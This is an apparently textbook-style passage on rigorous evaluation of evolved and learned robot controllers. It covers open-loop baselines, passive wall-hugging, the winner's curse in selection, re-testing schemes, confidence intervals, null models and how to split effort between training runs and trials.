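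Replacing some actions with random ones disturbs the agent throughout the trial, but it can also penalize good control. In the game Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can send the character over the edge. With sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, the agent can change its choice before the repeated action does damage. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, turns sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of the two algorithms compared, DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow still outperformed DQN.

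### Tasks that need no feedback

An open-loop controller may succeed because the task itself requires little or no response to the surroundings. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this on five standard tasks in which simulated bodies learn to walk, run, hop or swim. Their controller moved each joint in a fixed rhythm:

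q(t) = a·sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here q is the desired position of the joint, a is the size of the swing, b is its centre, and φ sets the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase θ advances at a different speed in each half of the cycle. The formula does not depend on the body's position or balance, so a computer could work out the whole sequence before the body moved.

An evolutionary algorithm tuned the fixed rhythm's roughly dozen parameters. Raffin and colleagues compared the result with several reinforcement-learning algorithms, using ten training seeds and a million steps for each. The rhythm performed about as well overall as PPO, with about 1/800 as many parameters. On four of the tasks, it earned between 23% and 47% of the score of SAC, the strongest of the reinforcement-learning algorithms. On the swimming task, the rhythm scored 356 and SAC scored 240.

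Success on a task is poor evidence of feedback if a controller without feedback can do as well. If a fixed sequence of turns, tuned with as much effort as the evolved controller, reaches the exit of a maze just as often, the evolved controller may still steer by the walls, but its success rate in those trials is not evidence that it does. Experimenters can check for this by tuning an open-loop baseline before they interpret the result.

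SAC scored higher on the other four tasks, which suggests that feedback helped there. But the fixed rhythm was restricted to a simple shape, and a more elaborate fixed sequence might have done better. The rhythm's scores are therefore a lower limit on what open-loop control can achieve.

The two kinds of controller differed more clearly when disturbed. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor or made it fail, SAC's performance fell rapidly but the fixed rhythm was unaffected. When they pushed the bodies in random directions, about 50 times per trial, the fixed rhythm also performed worse.

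The sensor failures also suggest that an agent can depend coincidentally on a sensor its task doesn't require. Ordinary SAC was highly sensitive to one sensor, but SAC trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it and coped much better when the noise increased. Raffin and colleagues concluded that the sensor wasn't essential to the task. Similarly, a maze robot might stop working when its left-hand sensor fails, even if it never used that sensor to hold its distance from the wall. This is one reason sensor interventions need careful design.

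Open-loop control can also be the better choice in practice. Raffin and colleagues transferred controllers from simulation to a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. The controller trained with SAC averaged 0.81 m/s in simulation but only 0.04 m/s on the real robot, where its jerky commands worked badly. The open-loop controller, which followed a fixed rhythm, went from 0.55 to 0.36 m/s. It had no strategy for responding to the ground, but the move to the real robot slowed it much less.

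The simulations were "open-loop" only with respect to the body's balance and direction. A low-level controller still used feedback to control the joint angles, comparing each joint's actual position with the position set by the rhythm and applying a corrective torque. Similarly, many wheeled robots have a circuit that uses feedback to hold each wheel at its commanded speed, but this does not keep the robot at a particular distance from a wall.

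### Staying at the wall without sensing it

Physicists call anything that propels itself, from a bacterium to a toy robot, an active particle. They have found that active particles gather at walls even if nothing attracts them there. *Active Particles in Complex and Crowded Environments* (2016) explains that when an active particle meets a flat wall at an angle, the wall stops the part of its motion directed into the wall, and the rest carries it along the wall. *Physics of Microswimmers* (2014) adds that particles pointing up collect at the top wall and particles pointing down collect at the bottom one. They stay until random turning points them away.

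Fily, Baskaran and Hagan (2014), in *Dynamics of Self-Propelled Particles Under Strong Confinement*, worked out the mathematics for particles that have no sensors and ignore one another. Take a round room of radius R and a particle of speed v at its wall. Let s be the distance it has moved along the wall and φ the angle between its heading and the direction straight into the wall. Then

s′ = v·sin φ

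φ′ = random turning − (v/R)·sin φ

The particle doesn't steer, even though the last term of the second equation always pushes φ back towards zero, as a steering law would. Its heading changes only at random, and φ shrinks because the particle slides along the wall to the point where the wall is perpendicular to its heading. An observer who fitted a feedback model to its path could still easily find a positive "gain".

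A robot against the wall of a circular room leaves it only if φ, the angle between its heading and the direction straight into the wall, passes 90 degrees. The typical size of φ is √(RD/v), where R is the room's radius, v is the robot's speed, and D measures how fast its heading wanders. At 0.5 m/s in a room of radius 1 m, with D = 0.01 radians² per second, φ is typically about 8 degrees, so the robot will almost never turn far enough to leave.

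This robot mostly pushes against one stretch of wall, so an observer would soon see that it isn't a wall-follower. With a slight constant turn, it could be mistaken for one for longer. If one wheel runs fast and turns the robot at a rate ω, the angle φ settles where sin φ = ωR/v, and the robot slides along the wall at speed ωR. At 0.1 radians per second, it laps the room every 63 seconds, always in the same direction. It keeps circling as long as its natural turning circle, here 5 m in radius, is larger than the room. The calculation ignores friction and any twisting of the body on contact, either of which could stop a real robot from sliding.

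The problem arises in practice with toy robots. Sinaasappel, Prathyusha and colleagues (2025), in *Collecting Particles in Confined Spaces by Active Filamentous Matter*, joined Hexbugs, small robots that move by vibrating on bristles, into flexible chains. They placed triangular deflectors around the edge of the arena to send the chains back towards the middle, and used the same deflectors in their simulations to stop the chains from getting trapped along the wall. In *Free chiral self-propelled robots compared to active Brownian circle swimmers* (2026), the experimenters moved a Hexbug back to the centre by hand whenever it touched a wall. They also discarded the first and last eighths of each recorded path, partly to remove the effects of the walls.

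Time spent near a wall is therefore weak evidence of wall-following, even after allowing for how much of the floor lies close to one. In the round room of the example, 36% of the floor lies within 20 cm of the wall, so a robot that visited every part of the floor equally would spend 36% of its time there. But the robot without sensors spends nearly all its time there, so 36% is the wrong baseline for judging whether an evolved robot that spends 90% of its time near the wall has a preference for walls.

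An agent can also keep a steady distance from a wall without a control strategy. A round robot with a radius of 10 cm that slides along a wall keeps its centre exactly 10 cm away, with less variation than most feedback controllers could manage. A visible gap is better evidence of control, but physical forces can produce one too. In *Curvature-driven wall accumulation in chiral active particles* (2026), one force repels simulated particles from the wall and another pushes them along it. The particles travel beside the wall at a stable distance without sensing or steering. They accumulate at a ring-shaped wall but not noticeably at a straight one.

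Passive contact also depends on how steadily the robot holds its heading. *Aggregation and Segregation of Confined Active Particles* (2014) found that simulated disks gathered at the walls of a box only if their headings changed slowly enough. In *Transport of active particles in an open-wedge channel* (2019), the accumulation fell steadily as random turning increased, until it almost vanished. Adding random turns to a robot's movement should therefore make a passive robot stay at the wall less reliably. A robot with feedback would correct the turns unless they were too large or frequent.

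The shape of the wall also matters. In a small room with straight sides, Fily and colleagues' particles collected in the corners, in proportion to how sharply the wall turned there. A robot that follows walls by feedback should keep moving through corners unless its steering fails there. At an outside corner, such as the edge of a pillar, a robot held against the wall only by its forward motion tends to go straight on, as Matarić's robot with whiskers would, while one with feedback can turn and follow the next side.

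## How selection rewards luck

A controller that succeeds half the time will rarely succeed ten times in a row. But if an experimenter tests a thousand of them, one may well do it, and selection will keep that one.

### The winner's curse

A measured score x has two parts:

x = q + e

Here q is the controller's true quality, its average score over all the trials it could face, and e is the error from the particular trials it got. The error averages zero for a controller chosen in advance, but not for the highest scorer, because a controller can reach the top through a high q, a high e or both.

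Suppose two controllers each succeed half the time, and each gets one trial, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The higher score is 1 unless both fail, so it averages 0.75, although each controller's true success rate is 0.5. *Valuing Winners* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the general rule that, on average, the larger of two estimates is at least as large as the larger of the two true values.

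This overestimate is called the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists earlier work on it, including a 1971 paper by Capen and colleagues on auctions where the item is worth the same to every bidder. The winner of such an auction is often the bidder who overestimated its value most.

If N controllers are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best score exceeds the true quality by κs on average. The factor κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. For large N, it is roughly

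κ ≈ √(2 ln N)

The approximation overestimates κ, giving 3.72 for 1,000 controllers when the exact value is 3.24. The exact value grows slowly, reaching only 3.85 for 10,000 controllers.

### A thousand coin-tossing controllers

Take 1,000 controllers that each succeed exactly half the time, and give each one ten trials. A single controller has a chance of 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of succeeding in all ten. The expected number of perfect scores is therefore 0.98, and the chance of at least one is

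1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

If no controller is perfect, the best score is almost certainly 9, so the top score averages about 9.6 out of 10. (The normal approximation gives slightly over 10 here, because it takes no account of the ceiling.)

More generations make a perfect score nearly certain. If each generation adds 1,000 new controllers that are no better than the last, the chance of at least one perfect score is over 99% after five generations and about 99.99% after ten. An algorithm that keeps its best controller without re-testing it also keeps that score until the end of the run. The graph of best fitness rises to 100% and stays there, as it would if the population had learned the task.

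New trials would show that the winner was lucky. In 100 of them, it should succeed about 50 times, with roughly a 95% chance of between 40 and 60 successes. Its chance of succeeding in all of the next ten trials is 1 in 1,024, the same as any other controller's.

### How much of a high score is real

Controllers in a real population differ in quality, so the winner usually deserves part of its lead. Suppose the true qualities have mean μ and standard deviation τ, each trial adds noise with standard deviation σ, and each controller gets t trials. The expected true quality of a controller that scored x is

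E(q | x) = μ + h(x − μ), where h = τ² / (τ² + σ²/t)

The factor h, between 0 and 1, shrinks the score towards the population mean. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, write the same estimate as a weighted average. This is equivalent to adding σ²/τ² trials to every controller's record, each with a score equal to the population mean.

If the true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation τ of 10 percentage points, the noise variance of a single trial is about 0.24. Dividing this by the variance of the true rates, 0.01, gives the number of extra trials to add to each controller's record, which is 24, with 12 counted as successes. A controller with ten successes out of ten then gets an estimate of (12 + 10)/(24 + 10), or 65%. In the coin-tossing population, τ is zero, so h is zero and the estimate stays at 50%.

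Selection can still work well when the winning score is too high. If each of 1,000 such controllers gets 100 trials, the top scorer will score about 86% but have a true success rate of about 79%. The controller with the highest true success rate succeeds about 82% of the time. The winning score is therefore 7 points too high, but the chosen controller is only 3 points worse than the best one available. *Valuing Winners* separates these two errors, since someone who only wants to choose the best option doesn't need an accurate estimate of how good it is. Anyone who also publishes the 86% does need that estimate to be accurate.

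### Luck in a fixed set of tests

If every controller starts from the same ten positions, selection favours controllers that happen to do well from those positions. They can score far worse from others, and repeating noise-free trials from the same ten won't reveal the difference.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each generation, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a fixed set of test questions. They used 600 other questions to estimate true accuracy. By the end, the score exceeded estimated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In one setting with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy didn't improve.

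An experimenter who selects maze robots by how well they perform from 16 fixed starting positions runs the same kind of loop and should expect the same kind of error. The exact figures won't apply to robots, because robot controllers are very different from instructions for a language model.

### Checkpoints, seeds and videos

The winner's curse applies whenever someone chooses the best of several results, including after evolution has finished. It often arises when experimenters choose a checkpoint, a copy of the controller saved during training. Suppose a run saves 50 checkpoints that each succeed 80% of the time, and the experimenter tests each in 20 trials. There is a 44% chance that at least one will succeed in all 20.

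Choosing the best training seed is partly legitimate, because some runs really do produce better controllers. Suppose 20 runs yield controllers whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test adds noise of the same size. The highest scorer will lead the average by about 26 points, but only about 13 of those points will reflect a better controller. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved ways of combining small language models to write code, found that the best design after re-testing did not come from the run with the highest score during the search. Scores in the main tests fell by 5–7% when the experimenters averaged five runs instead of relying on one.

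The number of seeds can also change which method looks best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for evolving programs with language models. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty.

A chosen video is even weaker evidence because it shows only one trial. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 recorded attempts. A video of that success proves that the robot can reach the exit but doesn't show how often it does.

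### Where to spend extra trials

The simplest remedy is to give every controller more trials. Noise falls with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. In the coin-tossing population, the expected best score drops to about 66% with 100 trials per controller and to 55% with 1,000. Running 1,000 trials per controller takes a million trials per generation, which the experimenter could have used to test new controllers. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) proposes setting the number of repeats during the run by weighing the expected improvement against the evaluations it requires.

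Re-testing only the survivors takes far fewer trials. About 11 of the 1,000 coin-tossers score 9 or 10, and giving each of them another 100 trials adds only 1,100 to the original 10,000. Their new scores will be close to 50%. But if the experimenter then picks the best of the 11 by its new score, that score will again be too high, by about 8 points.

Jaśkowski and Kotłowski studied how to divide a fixed number of trials among controllers when choosing the final one. With 1,024 controllers and 10,240 trials, equal testing gives each controller 10. In their tournament, every controller gets 5 trials per round and the lower-scoring half drops out after each round until one remains, so the two finalists get 50 trials each. In their simulations, equal testing performed poorly even under moderate noise, and one of their adaptive procedures was nearly optimal in most cases.

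Recent work applies the same idea to programs that language models evolve. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) narrows the final candidates to 30, 15, 8 and then 1 as the number of test items rises from 30 to 300. *AdaEva* (2026) uses halving during the search itself, and its second version drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows it is worse.

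That second version is a form of racing. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, test all the controllers in a generation repeatedly and keep a confidence interval for each. A controller leaves the race when its interval lies clearly above or below those of enough others. Very bad controllers therefore use up only a few trials. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average after t trials is within

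√(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

of the true one. At δ = 0.05 this is 43 points after 10 trials and 14 points after 100. To separate a 60% controller from a 50% one, the race would need about 740 trials of each, and more once it allows for the number of comparisons. The Bernstein version narrows the interval faster when a controller's scores vary little. Neither helps with the coin-tossers, which have no real difference to find, so the race would nearly always run until it reached its limit on trials.

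### When re-testing slows the search

Re-testing during evolution has another drawback. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) analysed an algorithm with one parent and one mutated child per step. Its task was to turn a string of n random bits into all ones, and the score was the number of ones before the first zero. With probability q, noise flipped one bit before scoring.

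If the algorithm re-scores the parent for every comparison, earlier work showed that it remains efficient only when the noise rate is at most of order (log n)/n². Antipov and Doerr proved that an algorithm that trusts the parent's first score needs at most about

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)²

steps. At a noise rate of 20% this is less than twice the noise-free bound. A falsely high score does block progress for a while, but a good mutation can soon produce a child that deserves it. Re-scoring gives noise a new chance at every step to make a good parent look bad, and the algorithm may then replace it with a worse child.

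The result may not extend to maze robots. The algorithm drew a single new score each time, whereas an experimenter can average all of a controller's trials. The proof also concerns how soon the search finds the best solution, not whether the scores stored along the way are accurate.

Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs, none of these rules beat simply keeping a change if it scored better.

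Removing programs at random reduces the effect of luck without extra trials. Reynolds evolved corridor programs using noisy tests and worried that "mediocre-but-lucky" programs would keep their places in the population, so he let random removal take even the best. This works because offspring don't inherit a program's luck. The descendants of a lucky program score no better than the rest, but a good program has probably left good descendants by the time it is removed. Random removal does sometimes eliminate the best program before it has reproduced.

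### A final test, used once

Even with these methods, the experimenter needs a held-out test to get a score that is safe to publish. This test uses starting conditions, layouts or seeds that played no part in training or selection. The expected error of the held-out score is zero, however many controllers competed.

Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions, which took only a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. This removed the average bias from the reported improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was still as large as a typical improvement, so a held-out test also needs enough trials. A confidence interval shows whether it has them.

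A test stays fair only if its result doesn't influence which controller is chosen. An experimenter who runs five coin-tossing controllers through the same 100-trial test and reports the best one will overstate its success rate by about 6 percentage points.

### Archives full of lucky controllers

This problem is larger in quality-diversity algorithms because they select many winners at once. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the highest-scoring controller, or elite, in each cell. A grid for maze robots might use average distance from the wall and average speed. One cell would then hold the best slow wall-follower, and another the best robot that keeps to open floor.

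*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that can occur when each controller is tested only once. A controller may score too high and replace a better one in its cell. It may also be placed in the wrong cell, as when a faulty sensor reading makes a four-legged walk look like a three-legged one. In the maze grid, a robot that slid along a wall once by chance would be placed in a wall-follower's cell, and if it was fast enough, no real wall-follower could replace it. Over time, only luckier controllers can replace lucky ones, so the archive's scores become more and more unrealistic.

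Researchers call the result an illusory archive. To correct it, Flageat and colleagues estimate each controller's true score and behaviour. When they can't get these directly, they use the median of 512 new trials. They then sort the controllers into an empty grid. Controllers that land in the same cell compete for it, and the cells they filled before may stay empty.

Several methods try to prevent the problem during the search, and all of them give something up:

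- Fixed sampling tests every controller many times before it can enter. With 1,024 trials per generation and 32 per controller, only 32 new controllers get a test instead of 1,024.
- Adaptive sampling, which Justesen and colleagues introduced in 2019, re-tests an elite each time it defeats a challenger. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) notes that some elites then prove to belong elsewhere, and moving them leaves empty cells.
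- Archive-Sampling re-tests the whole archive every generation. With 1,024 cells and two controllers in each, that takes 2,048 trials before any new controller gets one.
- Deep-Grid does no re-testing and lets newcomers replace elites even if they score lower, much as Reynolds used random removal. It struggles when noise often puts controllers in the wrong cell.

More testing doesn't guarantee a more dependable archive. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) compared how consistently the chosen controllers repeated their behaviour. Archive-Sampling did significantly better than plain MAP-Elites, but fixed sampling only matched plain MAP-Elites, probably because it explored too little and found fewer controllers.

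Flageat and colleagues' method, Extract-ME, uses a quarter of each generation's trials for re-testing. It removes elites from the archive, re-tests them, combines the new results with the old ones, and makes the elites compete for places again alongside the new controllers. Over ten runs per task, it matched the best existing method on each task and beat every existing method on a simulated four-legged walker. The same change improved a gradient-assisted version of MAP-Elites on all three tasks tested, without any extra trials. At least for archives, moderate re-testing seems to be worth the trials it uses.

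### When noise helps and when it misleads

Noise in trials discourages brittle controllers, as Reynolds found, but it also creates lucky scores. The number of trials decides which effect is stronger.

Suppose a population contains 990 brittle controllers and 10 robust ones. Without noise, the brittle controllers always succeed, but noise reduces their success rate to 50%. The robust ones succeed 80% of the time with or without noise. The table gives the chance that the top scorer is robust, with ties broken at random.

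| Trials per controller | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 30 | almost 0 | 99% |

Without noise, adding trials only makes selection favor brittle controllers more strongly. With a single noisy trial, about 495 brittle controllers succeed by luck, far outnumbering the 8 or so robust ones that succeed. With 30 trials, brittle controllers can seldom match robust ones by luck.

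The formula for the winner's curse gives a rough minimum number of trials. Let g be the gap in true success rate that noise opens between robust and brittle controllers. The luckiest of the brittle ones gains about κσ/√t, so the average robust controller matches it when

t ≈ (κσ / g)²

With κ = 3.24, σ = 0.5 and g = 0.3, this gives 29 trials, but with a gap of only 10 points it gives about 260. An experimenter therefore needs fewer trials if the disturbances widen the gap. The 10-degree turn at the start widens it for memorised routes, whereas randomly ending a tenth of all trials would hurt brittle and robust controllers equally and add only luck.

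## Measuring success across starting conditions and training seeds

A controller's success rate depends on the starting conditions used to measure it. Suppose an evolved robot always finds the door of a 10 m by 10 m room when it starts within 1 m of a wall, but only 40% of the time when it starts anywhere else. The strip within 1 m of the walls covers 36% of the floor, so the robot succeeds about 62% of the time when starts are spread evenly over the room. An experimenter who always started it beside a wall would measure 100%.

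*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines evaluation as estimating a policy's average score over a probability distribution of environments. For a maze robot, the distribution might give every free spot on the floor and every heading an equal chance. The experimenter should write the distribution down before the first trial and draw the starts from it at random, because someone who picks starts during the test can easily leave out the awkward ones without noticing.

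A single success rate also doesn't show where the failures happen. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time might have a 10% chance of failing from every start, or it might always fail from a tenth of them. To tell these apart, the experimenter can run it from a regular grid, say 25 positions with 8 headings each, and mark each of the 200 results on a floor plan as an arrow pointing in the starting direction. Scattered failures suggest noise. If the failures all begin with the robot facing the same pillar, the controller probably has a specific weakness. Repeating the failed starts with new evaluation seeds should confirm which it is, because about 90% of the repeats will succeed if every start has the same chance of failure, and none will if the robot always fails from those starts.

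A grid of starting conditions that is fine enough to cover the problem regions finds failures that a few random starts could miss. If a controller fails from 5% of starts, there is a 36% chance that 20 random starts will include none of them. Random starts are still better for estimating the overall success rate, because the usual formulas for its uncertainty assume random sampling.

### How much 20 trials can show

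Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials from random starts. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with this result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study in which language models set up the training of robot policies, states it as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If experimenters repeated the 20-trial test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

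A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77% to 103% for the same result. When every trial succeeds, it gives an interval of zero width, so three successes in three trials would imply a true success rate of exactly 100%.

Evaluations commonly run too few trials to measure success rates precisely. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, runs 10 trials per task and warns that this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for claims about a single task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) used 300 trials per condition with varied starting conditions, which reduces it to below 6 points.

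Some researchers prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives a probability for each possible value of the true success rate. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) assumes that all rates are equally likely before the test. After s successes in n trials, the result is a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. For 18 successes in 20 trials, its central 95% also runs from 70% to 97%, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

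A program with a perfect test record may still fail sometimes. Reynolds's corridor programs faced up to 64 runs in a fitness test. If a program's true failure rate is f, its chance of completing all 64 is (1 − f)⁶⁴, which drops to 5% only when f reaches 4.6%. A program that fails about once in 22 runs could therefore plausibly pass. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a slightly stricter convention, which leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one, and calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials still allow a true success rate as low as 83.2%. These limits apply only to a controller chosen before the test, because selecting a program for its clean record introduces the winner's curse.

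The formulas also assume that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. Ten trials on a failing battery might all go wrong for the same reason. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and how to train them, notes that claims about handling new objects depend on the number of objects tested, however many times the robot picks up each one. Similarly, the number of mazes limits the evidence for claims about new mazes.

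### Comparing two controllers

The difference between two success rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes an example in which two policies had 20 trials each and their scores differed by 18 percentage points, but the lower-scoring policy still had more than a 10% chance of being the better one.

Running both controllers from the same starts reduces this uncertainty. Suppose controller A succeeds from 80 of 100 starts and controller B from 70. If each controller had its own sample of starts, two equally good controllers would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. If they shared the same starts, the experimenter can ignore those where both succeeded or both failed. Suppose A alone succeeded from 15 starts and B alone from 5. Equally good controllers would split these 20 starts at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.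 By the survey's calculation, detecting a 20-point difference in success rate takes 57 matched pairs at conventional error rates, though the number depends on how often the two controllers' results differ.

Checking the difference after every trial and stopping as soon as it looks significant makes a false result more likely, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Sequential tests correct for these repeated checks. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies within 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials for the same reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to scores that carry more information than success or failure. For a maze robot, such a score might be the remaining distance to the exit when time runs out.

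### What a robot without a strategy would score

An interval shows how well a controller does, but a 90% success rate may mean little if the task is easy. For comparison, the experimenter uses the same body, starts and time limit to run a null model, which is a deliberately simple controller without the strategy in question.

A robot that always drives straight ahead is a constant-action null model. If it starts at a random place with a random heading in a round room where a door occupies a tenth of the wall, it will hit the door 10% of the time, because it is equally likely to hit any part of the wall.

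Now let the robot choose a random new heading, pointing back into the room, each time it meets the wall. It is a simple kind of persistent random walk, since it keeps each heading for a while before changing it. In a circle, a path that leaves the wall at an angle α to it meets the wall again after an arc of 2α. If every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely, the robot's next contact is equally likely to fall anywhere on the wall. Its chance of finding the door within k contacts is therefore

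1 − 0.9ᵏ

The random robot has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 contacts, which take about 50 seconds at 0.5 m/s in a room of radius 1 m. It reacts to contact but never holds a distance from the wall, yet it would succeed in at least 18 of 20 trials more than half the time. An evolved robot that scored 18 out of 20 under the same time limit would therefore be unremarkable. With a limit of 10 seconds, the random robot would make only about four contacts and succeed roughly a third of the time, so a shorter limit would make the test much more informative.

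Random actions are usually an easier null model to beat than a persistent random walk, which keeps each heading for several steps. In open space, a robot that picks a new heading for every 25 cm step is typically about 2.5 m from its start after 100 steps, while one that keeps each heading for ten steps is typically about 8 m away. An evolved controller that beats the first but not the second may have evolved only a tendency to hold its heading. The persistent walk is also a useful baseline for time spent near walls, if the simulation lets it slide along them as the evolved robot can.

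Networks with random weights are a closer comparison for neuroevolution because they have the same structure as the evolved controllers. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested such networks on five widely used control tasks. They generated 10,000 random networks for each of three small architectures and ran each network for 20 trials without training. The table compares the best average score on each task with the score that counts as solving it. It covers only networks without a bias input, a constant signal that usually lowered scores.

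| Task | Solved at | Best random network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 195 | 200.0 |
| MountainCarContinuous (rock a weak car up a hill) | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar (the same with three fixed actions) | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −60 | −75.6 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance a rod) | −140 | −635.3 |

In CartPole, over 3% of the random networks without a hidden layer solved the task. If a fraction p of random networks can solve a task, the chance that N of them include at least one solver is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At 3%, a first generation of 100 networks contains a solver about 95% of the time, before any selection. In Pendulum, no random network came close, so a good score there is much better evidence that learning took place. As with Reynolds's random programs, though, a random network that beats a threshold may be a good feedback controller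 that is easy to find.

Network size also affects the score. In MountainCarContinuous, the winning network had two hidden layers, while the best network without hidden layers scored zero. A null model with the wrong architecture could therefore make a task look harder than it is for the controllers under study.

Oller and colleagues also looked at how each network's score varied from trial to trial. Networks with very low averages failed from every start, and those with the highest averages succeeded consistently. Many networks with averages in between solved the task only from favourable starts, so testing one of them from a single good start would give a perfect score.

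### The training run as the unit of replication

None of these tests can show how dependably a method produces good controllers. *Let's Play Again* (2019) uses the term "seeded model" for one trained agent, fixed by its settings and training seed, to distinguish that agent's performance from the method's reliability.

*TANDEM* (2026), a study of learning in groups of agents, uses separate sets of environment seeds for training, validation and the final test, and compares methods on 100 held-out episodes. Because it trained only one policy per method, it presents its comparisons as conditional on those training runs. The 100 episodes can show that one policy beats another in unseen worlds, but not that the method behind it would win again if the policies were retrained.

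Suppose an experimenter evolves a maze robot five times and measures these success rates:

98%, 97%, 12%, 95%, 10%

The mean success rate across the five runs is 62%, but no run produced a controller with a rate close to that. Three runs worked almost perfectly and two failed. The usual 95% interval for the mean, based on the spread of the five results, is about 4% to 121%. It exceeds 100% because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and these results form two clusters.

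A more useful measure is how often the method finds the strategy. Here it succeeded in three runs out of five, which gives a Wilson interval of about 23% to 88%, so the method might usually fail or seldom fail. Even ten successes in ten runs would give a lower limit of only 72%, according to the table in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, which counts each complete run of its procedure as one trial. Floreano and Keller describe cooperative pushing that evolved in all 20 replicates, which gives a lower limit of about 83%. Twenty successes in 20 trials of one robot would give the same limit, because the calculation uses only the numbers of successes and trials.

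Counting successful runs requires a definition of success, and a high score may not be enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated swimmer that can score about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming. A learning curve that climbs to 130 looks like successful training. Similarly, if three of five maze robots reach the exit, but one follows the wall and the other two just slide along it, only one run in five found the wall-following strategy.

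### Dividing the effort between runs and trials

An experimenter with limited time has to choose between more runs and more trials per run. Let S be the number of runs and E the number of trials of each resulting controller. B is the variance of the controllers' true success rates between runs, and W is the average variance of a single trial's result within a run. One controller's measured rate has variance B + W/E, because averaging E trials reduces only the noise within the run. Averaging over S independent runs then gives

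variance of the mean = B/S + W/(S·E)

More trials reduce only the second term. For example, if B = 0.09 and W = 0.16, true success rates typically differ from their average by 30 percentage points. That average, m, is 50%, because B + W = m(1 − m) for success-or-failure results. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean.

| Runs | Trials per run | Total trials | Standard error |
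|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.134 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.035 |

Five runs with 500 trials in total estimate the method's average only about as precisely as 14 independent trials would. Treating all 500 as independent gives a standard error of 0.022, which is about six times too small. Running ten times as many trials on the same five controllers barely improves the estimate, whereas spreading the original 500 trials over 20 runs nearly halves the error.

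The designs in the table don't cost the same, because 20 runs require four times as much evolution as five. If one run costs as much as c test trials, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error is to test each controller about

E = √(cW/B)

times and spend the rest on more runs. A run with 100 controllers, 100 generations and one trial per controller uses 10,000 trials. With the values above, E is then about 133. The low number of trials per run in the last row would make sense only if evolution were almost free.

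Real values of B can be much smaller. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured the variance between seeds for agents that learned to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data. On four tasks, two of which involve a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the average variance was between 0.0025 and 0.0043, a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points. These measurements include some trial noise, so the true variance between runs was probably lower. When B is this small, extra trials can be nearly as useful as extra runs. Evolution from scratch may well vary more than learning from fixed data, so an experimenter should estimate B from a few pilot runs by subtracting W/E from the variance of the measured rates.

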